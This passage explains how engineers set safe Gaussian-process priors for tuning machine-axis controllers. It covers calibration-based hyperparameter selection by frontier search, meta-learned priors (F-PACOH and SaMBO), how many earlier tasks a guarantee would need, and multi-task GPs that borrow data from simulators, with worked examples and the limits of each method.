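Engineers usually tune the same type of machine more than once, since a manufacturer tunes every axis it sells and a customer may retune one for a new load. Engineers can use the records of those earlier searches to estimate how quickly the safety margin changes with the gain, without putting a machine at risk. For ordinary Bayesian optimisation, *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2021) uses such records to train the prior before the search, so nobody has to specify it by hand. For safe optimisation, Rothfuss and colleagues first choose the lengthscale and variance of a plain GP so that its intervals would have been reliable on the earlier tasks, and then train a neural-network prior around that GP. An engineer can use the first stage alone and keep the plain GP as the prior.

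### The offline data

The data come from n earlier tasks. Task i is a sequence of Tᵢ evaluations, each with a setting and noisy readings of the objective and the constraint. The method assumes the earlier functions are representative of the new ones, for example because all are independent draws from the same random process. The readings within a sequence can depend on one another, so the data can come from earlier safe searches on the same robot under different conditions.

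The objective and the constraint have separate models, each with its own l and ν. The other parts of the prior are fixed in advance. The mean is zero, the kernel is a squared exponential, and each model uses one lengthscale for all the rescaled parameters. The engineer estimates the noise by repeating one setting several times.

Rothfuss and colleagues also prevent standardisation from moving the prior mean away from the safety limit. They divide the constraint readings by half the largest absolute value in the data but do not subtract the average, so zero still marks the limit.

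### Calibration and sharpness

The method needs a way to score a candidate pair of l and ν. It conditions the GP on some of a task's readings and predicts the others. A model is calibrated if its 80% intervals contain at least 80% of the new readings, its 90% intervals at least 90%, and so on. The calibration frequency is the share of levels at which this holds:

calibration frequency = (number of levels α at which the share of new readings inside their α-intervals is at least α) / (number of levels).

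The paper uses 20 levels, equally spaced from 0.8 to 1.

The second score measures sharpness as the average posterior standard deviation σ(x) at the settings where the new readings were taken. Lower values are better because very wide intervals, though always calibrated, would keep a safe search from leaving its seed.

Suppose an earlier axis of the same type gave margins of 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.4 at gains of 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. With ν = 1 and τ² = 0.01, the model predicts the last three margins from the first.

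| Lengthscale | Prediction errors, in standard deviations | Calibration frequency | Average σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44, 0.49, 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.90, 1.07, 1.31 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.61, 2.01, 2.46 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

With only three readings to predict, an interval at the 80% level or above must contain all three to pass. The 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side, and for the model with l = 0.3 at least one reading lies just outside it. That model passes at the other 19 levels. The model with l = 0.5 has the narrowest intervals but passes at only two levels, 98.9% and 100%. Every model passes at 100% because a Gaussian's 100% interval is infinitely wide.

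### Why the scores cover every split

A safe search consults its model after every evaluation, so the intervals have to be reliable with one reading as well as with a hundred. The method therefore splits each sequence after the first reading, after the second, and so on up to the last but one. At each split it conditions the model on the earlier readings and scores its predictions of the later ones. It averages the scores over the splits of each task and then over the tasks:

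c(l, ν) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1/(Tᵢ − 1) Σₜ (calibration frequency of task i, split after reading t).

The average standard deviation, s(l, ν), has the same form.

A safe search starts at its seed and works outwards, so predicting later readings from earlier ones often tests the same kind of extrapolation that the next search will rely on. The method also runs each sequence backwards and averages the two results, because valid intervals should be calibrated in any order. It could use further orderings, but this would take more computation.

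The chosen pair then solves

minimise s(l, ν) subject to c(l, ν) ≥ 1.

Rothfuss and colleagues require a score of 1, the maximum, only for the constraint model, so that model has to pass at every level in every split of every task. For the objective model they accept a score of 0.95, because its errors do not make the search unsafe. In the example above, l = 0.3 would be good enough for the objective but not for the constraint.

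Maximising the marginal likelihood over all the tasks would also use the data, but it adds up a score across tasks, so good predictions on most of them can outweigh overconfidence on one. The method here rejects a lengthscale and variance pair after a single failure on any task, even if the pair gives narrow intervals on the others.

Requiring a score of exactly 1 is also stricter than the usual calibration requirement. The last split of a sequence leaves one reading to predict, which must fall inside its 80% interval. Even under a correct prior, this happens only 80% of the time. With 20 tasks in both orders there are 40 such readings, and all of them would fall inside their intervals only about once in 7,500 attempts. The rule therefore tends to select wider intervals than a correct prior would give, which provides some protection against the weaknesses discussed below.

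### Frontier search

Scoring one pair takes a lot of computation. With 20 tasks of 400 readings in both orders, it requires calculating 15,960 posteriors. Rothfuss and colleagues therefore developed frontier search, an algorithm that finds a good pair by scoring only a few.

It relies on both scores changing in a predictable direction. A larger ν or a shorter l widens the intervals, which raises the average standard deviation and raises the calibration score or leaves it unchanged. Each query therefore rules out a whole corner of the plane of lengthscales and variances:

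- If a pair is calibrated, every pair with a shorter lengthscale and a larger variance is calibrated too, but less sharp, so the search can discard it.
- If a pair fails, every pair with a longer lengthscale and a smaller variance also fails.

Suppose l can lie between 0.1 and 1 and ν between 1 and 4, both on logarithmic scales. The first three queries might go as follows.

| Query | l | ν | Result | Newly ruled out | Total area ruled out |
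|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 2 | calibrated | l below 0.32 with ν above 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.41 | fails | l above 0.56 with ν below 1.41 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 2 | calibrated | l from 0.32 to 0.56 with ν above 2 | 44% |

The best pair so far is l = 0.56 with ν = 2. The remaining candidates lie between two staircase-shaped lines, one through the calibrated queries and one through the failed ones. The border between calibrated and uncalibrated pairs also lies between these lines, which are the frontiers the algorithm is named after.

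To choose a query, the algorithm finds the rectangle between the frontiers that contains the point furthest from the calibrated frontier. It considers three candidates: the centre of the rectangle, the middle of the side with the shortest lengthscale, and the middle of the side with the largest variance. For each candidate, it calculates the largest distance that would remain if the candidate passed and the largest that would remain if it failed. It then queries the candidate for which the greater of these two distances is smallest.

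The largest remaining distance limits how much sharpness the search can still be missing. Let D be the diagonal of the whole search area and L the steepest rate at which s changes within it. The theorem states that after at most

3^⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ queries, or roughly (1/ε)^1.59,

the best pair's average standard deviation is within L·D·ε of the optimum. The paper prints 1/ε as the last factor of this error, but the proof works only with ε. A grid of the same accuracy needs (1/ε + 1)² queries. For ε = 1/8, the theorem gives 27 queries for frontier search, compared with 81 for the grid.

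The count of 27 may be slightly too low. According to the proof, halving the distance in one rectangle takes up to three queries and leaves up to three smaller rectangles, so three rounds could take 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 queries. The growth rate is the same, and frontier search still needs fewer than half as many queries as the grid.

Rothfuss and colleagues used 20 queries in their experiments to search lengthscales from 0.01 to 5 and variances from 1 to 6. By either count, 20 queries guarantee only ε = 1/4, but the search did much better than this worst case. On the robot model described below, the remaining candidates were close to the border after a few queries. For 20 tasks of 400 readings, the 20 queries took about 95 seconds on 16 processor cores.

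### Where the shortcut fails

The search could discard good pairs if the scores did not change in the expected direction. Rothfuss and colleagues state that the average standard deviation provably falls as the lengthscale grows. They report, as an empirical rule, that the calibration score also falls in almost all cases, provided ν is at least as large as the variance of the readings.

When ν is smaller than that, the intervals are too narrow far from the data. A longer lengthscale can improve calibration because it extends the influence of each reading, so the posterior returns to the faulty prior more slowly. In this part of the plane, a failed query therefore doesn't show that longer lengthscales fail too.

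The remedy is to rescale the readings and keep ν at 1 or above, as the experiments did.

### The test on a simulated robot

Rothfuss and colleagues tested the selection rule on a simulation of Argus, a high-precision positioning system made by Schneeberger Linear Technology for inspecting semiconductor wafers. The task resembles the machine-axis example. The search tunes three gains, one in the position controller and two in the velocity controller, so that the axis settles quickly and accurately after a move. The constraint limits vibration, which the researchers measured from the strongest components of the velocity error in two frequency bands. The simulator includes the real machine's five most dominant resonances and the uneven magnetic pull of its motor.

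The offline data came from 20 tasks with 400 evaluations each. After running frontier search for 20 queries, the researchers checked whether the calibration score predicts safety. They ran a safe search of 200 evaluations with each pair in a grid of lengthscales and variances for the constraint model. Every search with a calibrated pair finished without a violation.

This test is direct evidence for the rule because it compares the score with what happened in a search. It also covers many hyperparameter pairs, including ones that frontier search would not have selected. The test is practical only in simulation, because the bad pairs would cause damage on a real machine.

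The threshold has to be strict for the rule to work. The colour scale on the published map of calibration scores runs only from 0.998 to 1. With this much data, each score combines about 319,000 checks, so a score of 0.998 corresponds to about 640 failures. The threshold used for the objective, 0.95, would probably exclude few of the pairs on the map.

The test covers one simulated machine, and the same simulator produced both the offline data and the new searches, so the earlier tasks were representative by design. In a real factory, a new axis may have a worn bearing or carry a heavier load than any earlier one.

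### Average calibration and the safety guarantee

SafeOpt's guarantee requires the intervals to contain the true margin at every setting, after every evaluation. A calibrated model can still miss some readings. For example, the first split of a 400-reading sequence leaves 399 readings to predict, and at the level closest to β = 2, up to 16 of them can lie outside their intervals without lowering the score. The score also doesn't depend on where the misses are. Sixteen misses scattered across the middle of the safe region would do little harm, but sixteen at its edge that all overestimate the margin could lead to several unsafe evaluations.

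The new search will also choose different settings from those in the offline data, which an earlier search selected using its own prior. A search with a sharper prior has a larger safe set and soon evaluates settings near the edge of that set, which the earlier search may never have visited. Good average performance at the old settings therefore does not rule out errors at the new ones.

Twenty tasks are also a small sample for predicting the next one. If an engineer tried one fixed prior on 20 randomly chosen tasks and saw no failures, the failure rate on new tasks could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The evidence from frontier search is weaker, because the algorithm selected the pair using the same 20 tasks. An engineer could check the chosen pair on a few held-out tasks, but so few would reveal only a large error.

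None of this makes the rule worse than the usual alternatives. A hand-picked lengthscale with β = 2 also has no valid guarantee, and often has not been tested on data. The calibration score can rule out a prior that is plainly overconfident on earlier machines, but it cannot provide the norm bound or the failure probability δ that the safety theorems use.

### Data from safe settings only

If the offline data come from safe searches, nearly all the readings are from settings that satisfy the constraint. The score can then be used to check whether the intervals are reliable inside the safe region, but it provides almost no information about settings that violate the constraint. The new search must predict which settings those are to determine where to stop.

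On the machine axis, suppose the margin is a constant 1.5 up to a gain of 0.55, then collapses at the resonance between 0.62 and 0.70. An earlier search stopped after readings of 1.5 at gains of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. Models with l ≥ 1 predict these readings well in every split. The method selects the sharpest calibrated intervals, so it would choose a lengthscale of at least 1. With ν = 1 and β = 2, the new search would then certify the whole resonance as safe, as in the earlier marginal-likelihood example.

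Rescaling the constraint readings has the same weakness. In this example the largest reading is 1.5, so one rescaled unit is 0.75. A true margin of −15 at the resonance would become −20 in rescaled units, but even the largest variance in the search range, 6, implies a standard deviation of only 2.4.

Real offline data should usually be better than this. SafeOpt deliberately evaluates the edge of its safe set, so a long enough search records how the margin falls near the limit. Rothfuss and colleagues collected their data with SafeOpt and chose conservative settings so that it would keep exploring. On the simulated Argus, these data were good enough to separate safe priors from unsafe ones. The danger is greatest when the earlier searches were short, or when the margin drops so suddenly that a cautious search records no decline before it stops.

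A few readings from unsafe settings would make the test much more informative. Engineers sometimes have such readings from accidents or from deliberate tests on a machine they were willing to damage, and the method can use them unchanged.

### The prior behind the data

Someone also had to choose a safe prior for the searches that produced the offline data. For the Argus data, Rothfuss and colleagues set the lengthscale by hand to 0.4 for the constraint and 0.2 for the objective, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. An engineer working on a new type of machine would have to choose this prior without data from earlier tasks.

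The lengthscale of 0.4 is also hard to reuse, because it applies to gains rescaled so that each range is about 3.5 units wide and because the paper writes the kernel in two ways. If the kernel is exp(−d²/l²), 0.4 is equivalent to a lengthscale of 0.28 in the form exp(−d²/2l²), or 8% of the range. If it is exp(−d²/2l), as in the appendix, 0.4 is equivalent to 0.63, or 18% of the range.

Collecting the data can take much longer than the search it is meant to speed up. The 20 tasks require 8,000 evaluations, whereas controller tuning on hardware often takes only tens. At one minute each, the 8,000 evaluations would take five and a half days on a real machine, with some risk of a violation at every evaluation. The method therefore makes most sense where the data already exist, or where one cautious campaign can serve many later searches. An engineer with such data could also keep the lengthscale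 used to collect them, since it has already been tested on 20 tasks. Frontier search is worth the extra step only if it finds a prior that is noticeably sharper and still calibrated.

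## What does meta-learning a whole prior add?

Frontier search uses the records of earlier tasks to choose two numbers, a lengthscale and a variance, which then apply at every setting. But the records may also show, for example, that on each of twenty earlier machine axes the margin was comfortable at low gains and fell sharply somewhere above 0.55. Meta-learning the prior uses this information by fitting the prior's whole mean function and kernel to the records, usually with neural networks.

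### What the mean and the kernel can store

The mean function stores where earlier tasks were safe. The kernel stores how the margin varied, including the directions and the parts of the range in which it varied most. In the method described below, a neural network Φ moves each setting to a new position, and a squared-exponential kernel is applied to the distances between the new positions:

k(x, x′) = ν exp(−‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² / 2l²).

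If two gains affect the margin only through their ratio, Φ can place all settings with the same ratio close together, so one test gives information about all of them. A separate lengthscale for each gain cannot do this, because lines of equal ratio do not run along either axis. Φ can also stretch the range near a resonance and compress it elsewhere, so one lengthscale no longer has to suit both the flat and steep parts.

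In the first worked example on the machine axis, the engineer measured a margin of 1.5 at the factory gain of 0.30. Suppose a prior learned from earlier axes has a mean of 1.4 at gains up to 0.50, and its Φ halves distances below 0.50 and quadruples those above it. The table shows what each part contributes to the prediction at a gain of 0.50, with ν, l, τ² and β unchanged.

| Prior | μ | σ | lower |
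|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GP | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 |
| Learned mean only | 1.46 | 0.80 | −0.13 |
| Learned kernel only | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Both | 1.49 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

With the learned kernel, the engineer can go straight from 0.30 to 0.50, whereas with the plain GP she would need further tests first. The learned prior is still conservative near the resonance. The correlation between 0.30 and 0.65 is only 0.002, so the pessimistic bound at 0.65 is about −2 if the learned mean returns to zero there.

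This kernel cannot represent how much the earlier tasks differed at each setting. When x = x′ the exponent is zero, so the prior variance is ν everywhere. If the margins of earlier axes were almost identical at low gains and widely scattered near the resonance, the kernel still has to use the same ν in both regions.

### Why few tasks make a flexible prior overconfident

The simplest way to train such a prior is to maximise the marginal likelihood of all the earlier tasks together. But the networks described below have about 4,600 parameters for three gains, and twenty tasks provide only twenty examples of what a task can look like, however many readings each one contains.

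Even a much simpler prior is overconfident when it is fitted to few tasks. Suppose the engineer knows the exact margin at one gain on each of n earlier axes, and these margins are random draws from one Gaussian. The maximum-likelihood prior uses their average as its mean and their average squared deviation as its variance. This variance tends to be too small, and the mean is uncertain too. With β = 2, the next axis's margin should fall below the interval 2.3% of the time, but it does so 14.6% of the time with three earlier axes, 8.9% with five and 3.6% with twenty.

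A second problem is that the marginal likelihood depends on the prior only at settings with readings, but the networks still produce a mean and correlations everywhere else. If the records come from safe searches, the settings without readings include the dangerous ones.

*Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* (Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues, 2021) shows that a meta-learned prior can be badly overconfident. It tested PACOH, an earlier method that discourages large network parameters but does not directly control the predictions. After training on 10 one-dimensional functions with 10 readings each, PACOH gave 95% intervals for a new function that were narrow across the whole range, even far from any reading, and most of the function lay outside them. A plain GP's intervals were too wide.

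### Pulling the prior towards a reference GP

Their own method, F-PACOH, penalises the predictions instead of the parameters. It compares the learned prior with a reference GP, which has a mean of zero and an ordinary squared-exponential kernel. (The paper calls this GP the "hyper-prior".) Training repeats these steps:

1. For an earlier task, choose 10 of its evaluated settings at random, and 10 more settings at random from the whole range.
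2. Compute the joint Gaussian distribution of the function's values at these 20 settings, once under the learned prior and once under the reference GP.
3. Measure how far the first distribution is from the second by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.
4. Adjust the network parameters to fit the task's readings better while keeping the divergence small.

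For n tasks with Tᵢ readings each, the loss to minimise is

J = (1/n) Σᵢ [ −(1/Tᵢ) ln p(yᵢ) + (1/√n + 1/(nTᵢ)) · KLᵢ ],

where p(yᵢ) is the marginal likelihood of task i and KLᵢ is the average divergence over the random choice of settings. Far from all the offline readings, the first term has almost no influence on the prior, so the second term pulls the prior towards the reference GP. Near the readings, the two terms compete.

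At a single setting, if the learned prior has mean m and standard deviation s and the reference has variance ν, the divergence is

½ (s²/ν + m²/ν − 1 + ln(ν/s²)).

With m = 0 and ν = 1, doubling the standard deviation adds 0.81 to the penalty, halving it adds only 0.32, and cutting it to a tenth adds only 1.81. The penalty therefore discourages moderate overconfidence less than excess caution, which matters where the readings favour narrow intervals.

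### The number of tasks sets the weight

The factor in front of the divergence determines how strongly the reference GP influences the result. This factor depends almost entirely on the number of tasks.

| Tasks | Readings per task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.326 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.224 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.158 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.158 |
| 160 | 100 | 0.079 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the weight that keeps the meta-learned prior close to the reference, while quadrupling the readings per task leaves it almost unchanged. Twenty tasks with 400 readings each therefore get a larger weight than 40 tasks with 100 each, despite having twice as many readings in total. The weight should depend mainly on the number of tasks, because more readings on the same axis give little information about how the next axis might differ.

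In their 2021 experiments, Rothfuss and colleagues multiplied the formula's weight by a factor κ between 0.0001 and 0.5, because the formula comes from worst-case bounds and may be too cautious on average. They tried 128 random combinations of κ, the reference lengthscale and several training settings, and kept the one with the best optimisation results on three validation tasks. This is reasonable for an objective but would be risky for a safety constraint, because a small κ weakens the protection against overconfidence and good optimisation results would not reveal the problem.

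### Calibration and speed without safety constraints

The 2021 paper tested F-PACOH on three families of synthetic functions and three tuning problems for machine-learning algorithms. It measured calibration error, the root-mean-square gap between the stated and actual coverage of the predictions across 20 confidence levels. In the table, "fitted GP" means a GP with a constant mean and squared-exponential kernel, trained on all the earlier tasks by marginal likelihood.

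| Problem | F-PACOH | PACOH | Fitted GP | Plain GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Camelback | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.085 |
| Hartmann | 0.049 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.089 |
| GLMNET | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| RPart | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.137 | 0.150 |
| XGBoost | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.107 | 0.182 |

F-PACOH had the lowest error of these four methods on every problem except GLMNET, where it was nearly tied with both GPs. Its advantage over the fitted GP was often small. The error measure counts overconfidence and excess caution equally, although only overconfidence is dangerous in a safe search.

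A second score in the same paper, average log-likelihood, is less favourable to the whole prior. It rewards predictions that are both accurate and suitably confident. The fitted GP was clearly better than F-PACOH on Camelback and XGBoost, the two were level on RPart, and F-PACOH was better on the other three problems. The paper's table therefore does not support its description of F-PACOH as among the best throughout. On some problems, a few well-fitted constants can predict as well as two neural networks.

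The optimisation results favour F-PACOH more clearly. The researchers ran GP-UCB with each prior on 10 unseen tasks and repeated the whole procedure, including training, with 25 random seeds. F-PACOH reached the lowest regret on all six problems. PACOH and most of the other learned priors improved quickly at first and then stalled at mediocre settings, as one would expect if overconfident intervals exclude the optimum.

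Another experiment started without an archive of earlier tasks. Each method optimised 10 related functions in turn, with 20 evaluations per function, starting with a plain GP and retraining its prior after every function. F-PACOH found better settings as it saw more functions, while most of the other learned priors did not consistently beat a plain GP. An engineer who tunes one axis after another is in a similar position, but the experiment had no safety constraint, so it cannot show whether the early priors would have been safe.

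### SaMBO

The reference GP matters more in a safe search, because the learned prior falls back on it wherever offline data are missing. If it is overconfident, the learned prior will probably be overconfident too. Rothfuss and colleagues therefore combine F-PACOH with frontier search in their work on safe priors. The combined method, SaMBO (safe meta-Bayesian optimisation), has three stages:

1. Frontier search chooses a lengthscale and variance for the objective model and another pair for the constraint model.
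2. F-PACOH trains a prior for each model, with the corresponding plain GP as its reference.
3. GoOSE or SafeOpt searches the new task with the two learned priors.

F-PACOH originally also learned the noise variance, but SaMBO fixes it at the value used in frontier search because the calibration scores were computed with that value. Training takes about four minutes for 20 tasks of 400 readings.

SaMBO applies the calibration requirement only to the reference GP, although the learned prior determines which settings count as safe. An engineer could check the learned prior too by holding out some of the earlier tasks and computing its calibration score on them. If it failed, the engineer could raise its ν to widen the intervals until it passed.

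The learned mean of the constraint model needs particular care because offline data from safe searches contain almost only positive margins. The network therefore tends to learn a positive mean, which makes the search less cautious. The penalty pulls the mean back towards zero where there are no readings, but the network's output changes smoothly, so the mean may still be well above zero just beyond the last safe reading.

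### Tests of SaMBO

The first family of synthetic tasks adds random waves to the Camelback function, a standard test function with two parameters. Each task has its own random constraint. The second family uses random versions of the Eggholder function, which has many local optima. Rothfuss and colleagues collected offline data from 40 tasks in each family, with 100 readings per task in the first and 200 in the second. For the Argus positioning system, they used the same 20 tasks as for frontier search, with 400 readings per task. The length of the move varies across these tasks from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, which changes how the axis responds to its three gains.

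They then ran searches on at least four unseen tasks of each kind, with five random seeds per task. Both versions of SaMBO came close to the optimum much faster than plain GoOSE and plain SafeOpt, and no run of any method broke the constraint. On the Camelback tasks, plain GoOSE still had a regret above 0.1 after 100 evaluations, and SaMBO with GoOSE did substantially better, even with less offline data. There was less to gain on the simulated Argus, since the plotted regret spans only about a factor of two.

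The paper's first version tested Argus only in simulation. The 2023 revision keeps the same numbers of tasks and readings and adds experiments on the real machine. In these experiments, the search minimised the position error after a move while limiting the vibration in the velocity signal. SaMBO again found good gains faster than the plain methods, without violating a constraint.

The comparison is fair in that the plain methods used the lengthscales and variances that frontier search found, so SaMBO's advantage must come from the learned mean and kernel. If the plain methods had used a cautious hand-picked prior, the difference would have mixed the effects of both stages.

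The tests do not show how much each of the two learned priors contributes. The search uses the objective's prior to predict where good settings usually are. The constraint's prior enlarges the safe set, and only errors in it make the search unsafe. If most of the gain comes from the objective's prior, an engineer could learn that prior alone, keep a plain GP for the constraint and get most of the speedup with no added risk. This is the version to try first on a machine where a violation is expensive.

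The safety evidence also covers few unseen tasks, and five seeds on the same task give little information about other tasks. If SaMBO is safe on four randomly chosen tasks, the share of tasks on which it fails could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The fact that it had no violations across several kinds of task is more reassuring than this figure suggests, but does not show that the failure rate is as low as a few percent.

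In a further test on the Camelback family, doubling the number of offline tasks reduced the final regret much more than doubling the readings per task. An engineer with a fixed number of offline evaluations should therefore spread them over more machines or operating conditions.

### How many tasks would a guarantee need?

SaMBO has no theorem bounding its constraint violations. Two other papers calculate how many earlier tasks a guarantee for a learned prior would require, and both arrive at numbers much larger than these experiments used.

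Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018), in *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, assume that the earlier functions and the new one are all draws from the same unknown GP. In the simplest version, every earlier function has a reading at each of the same M settings. The average at each setting gives the prior mean, and the covariance between readings at two settings gives the kernel value for that pair. The method therefore needs no kernel formula. To correct for overconfidence, it multiplies the posterior variance after t evaluations by

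(N − 1) / (N − t − 1),

where N is the number of earlier functions. With 52 functions and 30 evaluations, this makes the standard deviation 56% larger.

For a search of T evaluations, the theorem requires

N ≥ 4 ln(6/δ) + T + 2.

With δ = 0.05 and 30 evaluations, this means at least 52 earlier tasks. Forty tasks would allow only 18 evaluations, and 20 would allow none. If there are enough tasks, the regret falls towards a constant proportional to the noise as N and T grow. The confidence multiplier also depends on N. At the thirtieth evaluation it is 6.6 with 100 earlier tasks and 3.5 with 1,000.

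This theorem is about regret. A safety guarantee would need more, because the underlying result on the intervals holds for one setting at a time and SafeOpt needs all its intervals to hold simultaneously. The method also needs readings at the same settings in every task. Wang and colleagues can fill in missing readings under further assumptions, but a safe search systematically avoids dangerous settings, so its records contain no data for estimating the mean there.

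Their experiments do show that a learned prior can work well when data are plentiful. In one, a simulated robot had to choose a grasp, a base position and a place to put an object down. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation with squared-exponential kernels did worse than random choice, because distances between such settings mean little. A prior learned from records of 1,500 earlier problems did much better, but not when it was learned from only 1% of the records.

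*Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification* (Yuan and Doan, 2024) drops the assumption that the functions come from a GP. It proposes Trust-Bayes, which trains a prior under the condition that its intervals must contain the true function with a chosen probability, both before and after updating on data from a new task. Trust-Bayes imposes this condition on the learned prior, whereas SaMBO imposes its calibration condition on the reference GP.

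Trust-Bayes calculates a lower limit on coverage from the share of test readings inside the intervals. If each of n tasks has t test readings and the observed share is c, the limit is the largest value over γ between 0 and 0.5 of

(1 − 2γ) · (c − √(ln(2/γ)/(2nt)) − √(ln(2/γ)/(2n))).

The last term depends only on the number of tasks. The table gives the limit for the best possible case, in which each task has 200 test readings and every reading lies inside its interval.

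| Earlier tasks | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|
| 20 | 61% |
| 40 | 71% |
| 415 | 90% |
| 1,850 | 95% |

Even with unlimited readings per task, 20 tasks would guarantee only about 64% coverage. These limits are worst cases, so actual coverage may be far higher, but an engineer with 20 tasks cannot prove it with this method.

The guarantee has further gaps for safe optimisation. It covers settings drawn at random from a fixed distribution, but a safe search selects its settings and tends to test near the edge of the safe set. It also assumes that the readings are free of noise or that the noise is part of the function. The proof requires the prior to be fixed before the test readings are counted, but Trust-Bayes trains the prior on the same tasks. The limit would be valid only if an engineer calculated it on tasks not used in training.

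### When the new task is different

Both theories, like SaMBO, assume that the new task resembles the earlier ones. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that SaMBO may be unsafe if the new task differs systematically from the earlier ones or if there are too few offline data. In their experiments, the new tasks came from the same families as the old ones, so the results don't show whether SaMBO stays safe when the new task differs systematically.

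Suppose the next machine axis has a worn bearing, and its resonance starts at a gain of 0.45 instead of 0.62. At the factory gain the axis has a normal margin of 1.5, but at 0.50 the margin is −0.5. The plain GP in the first table gives a margin that low a probability of about 4% and does not classify 0.50 as safe. The fully learned prior gives it a probability of about one in 60,000, and the engineer could ruin the machine by trying 0.50 on the second test.

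The penalty in F-PACOH gives little protection here. It keeps the prior close to the reference GP where earlier tasks had no readings, but the earlier axes had many readings around 0.50, all safe. The learned prior therefore has the least uncertainty in the region where the worn axis differs from the earlier ones.

An engineer can check for such a difference by first testing a few gains close to the seed and comparing the readings with the learned prior's predictions. If the readings fall outside the intervals, the search should go back to the reference GP or to a more cautious prior. This check only detects differences visible near the seed, and the worn axis in the example would pass it at the factory gain. Moving outwards in smaller steps than the learned prior permits would give the engineer a better chance of seeing the margin fall in time, but it would also lose some of the speed the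 prior was meant to provide.

### Many parameters

With many parameters, a learned prior tends to stop being useful before it becomes unsafe. The same number of offline readings covers a much smaller share of the range, so the penalty makes the prior resemble the plain reference GP almost everywhere. The search is then about as slow as it would be without meta-learning. Rothfuss and colleagues expect no safe way around this unless the function depends on only a few combinations of the parameters.

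The penalty also becomes less reliable with more parameters, because F-PACOH estimates it from randomly chosen settings. With 20 tasks, 5,000 training steps and 10 random settings per task at each step, training checks at most a million settings. A grid of that size has 100 points along each axis for three parameters, but only about four for ten. The learned prior could be overconfident between the sampled settings without the penalty reflecting it. Rothfuss and colleagues do not expect F-PACOH to work well above about 50 parameters. The largest problem in their 2021 tests had ten, and the safe searches with SaMBO tuned only two or three.

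## Can simulators and similar machines supply the prior?

Meta-learning a prior requires records from many earlier tasks, but an engineer often has only one other source of data, such as a simulator of the machine axis or a second axis of the same type. A GP can use that source directly by treating its readings as weaker evidence about the new machine. The engineer can also run a simulator at dangerous gains without risk to get readings that safe searches never collect.

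### The multi-task GP

A multi-task GP models several systems at once. It multiplies an ordinary kernel over settings by a matrix B, which has one row and one column for each system:

covariance of gᵢ(x) and gⱼ(x′) = Bᵢⱼ · k(x, x′).

For two systems with the same kernel variance ν, B has ones on its diagonal and the correlation ρ between the systems off the diagonal. Suppose the engineer measures a margin y in the simulator, without noise, at a gain never tried on the real axis. The model's prediction for the real margin at that gain has mean ρy and variance ν(1 − ρ²). This leaves 19% of the prior variance when ρ = 0.9 and 75% when ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, the interval is only 13% narrower than it would be without the simulator.

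In these formulas, ρ has the same role as the correlation between two gains on one machine. With ν = 1 and β = 2, a simulated margin of 1.5 can certify the same gain on the real axis only if ρ is at least 0.8.

Now suppose the engineer runs the simulator at enough gains to know its margin everywhere. The simulated margin is 1.5 at the factory gain of 0.30 and 1.4 at 0.50. One test on the real axis at 0.30 also gives 1.5. The table shows the prediction for the real axis at 0.50, with l = 0.2 and τ² = 0.01 as before.

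| Correlation with the simulator | μ | σ | lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no simulator) | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.69 | −0.23 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

With ρ = 0.9, the engineer can go straight to a gain of 0.50. If a worn bearing has lowered the true margin there to −0.5, that step violates the constraint. The probability of a margin that low is less than one in ten million under the model with ρ = 0.9, but just under 1% under the model with ρ = 0.5, which does not certify the gain as safe. The harm a misleading simulator can do therefore depends on the assumed correlation.

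### Estimating the correlation

Software for multi-task GPs usually estimates ρ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which works badly with little data. In the example, the only gain tested on both systems gave 1.5 on each. For that pair, the likelihood is highest at ρ = 1, where it is about nine times as high as at ρ = 0.5. With ρ = 1, every simulator run counts as a test of the real machine.

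The problem also occurs with larger data sets. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, built two source functions that each had a true correlation of 0.8 with the target. They fitted a multi-task GP to five readings of the target and four of each source. In one typical run, the estimated correlations were +1.00 and −0.95. Over 25 runs, the estimates often had the wrong sign or an extreme value.

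They also give a lower limit on the error. If N settings have readings on both systems, the standard error of the estimated correlation is at least

(1 − ρ²) / √(N(1 + ρ²)).

For ρ = 0.5 and five shared settings, this is 0.30. Settings closer together than a lengthscale add little. By the paper's estimate, a region two lengthscales wide therefore counts as two pairs at most, however many tests the engineer runs in it. A safe search starts in a region this small.

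Hvarfner and colleagues studied ordinary optimisation, where a wrong correlation only wastes evaluations. In a safe search, getting the sign of the correlation wrong would be worse than getting its size wrong. With ρ = −0.95, a simulated margin of −2 becomes a predicted margin of +1.9 on the real machine, with a pessimistic bound of about 1.3. The search would therefore class the gain as safe because it was dangerous in simulation.

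Hvarfner and colleagues recommend fitting each system's mean and scale as part of the model, ruling out negative correlations, and testing some of the same settings on both systems. The last is easy with a simulator, since the engineer can simulate every gain already tried on the real axis. On the simpler test problems, these changes improved the multi-task GP until it performed as well as a GP that used no data from the other systems. On harder problems, it often still performed worse.

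### A bound over a range of correlations

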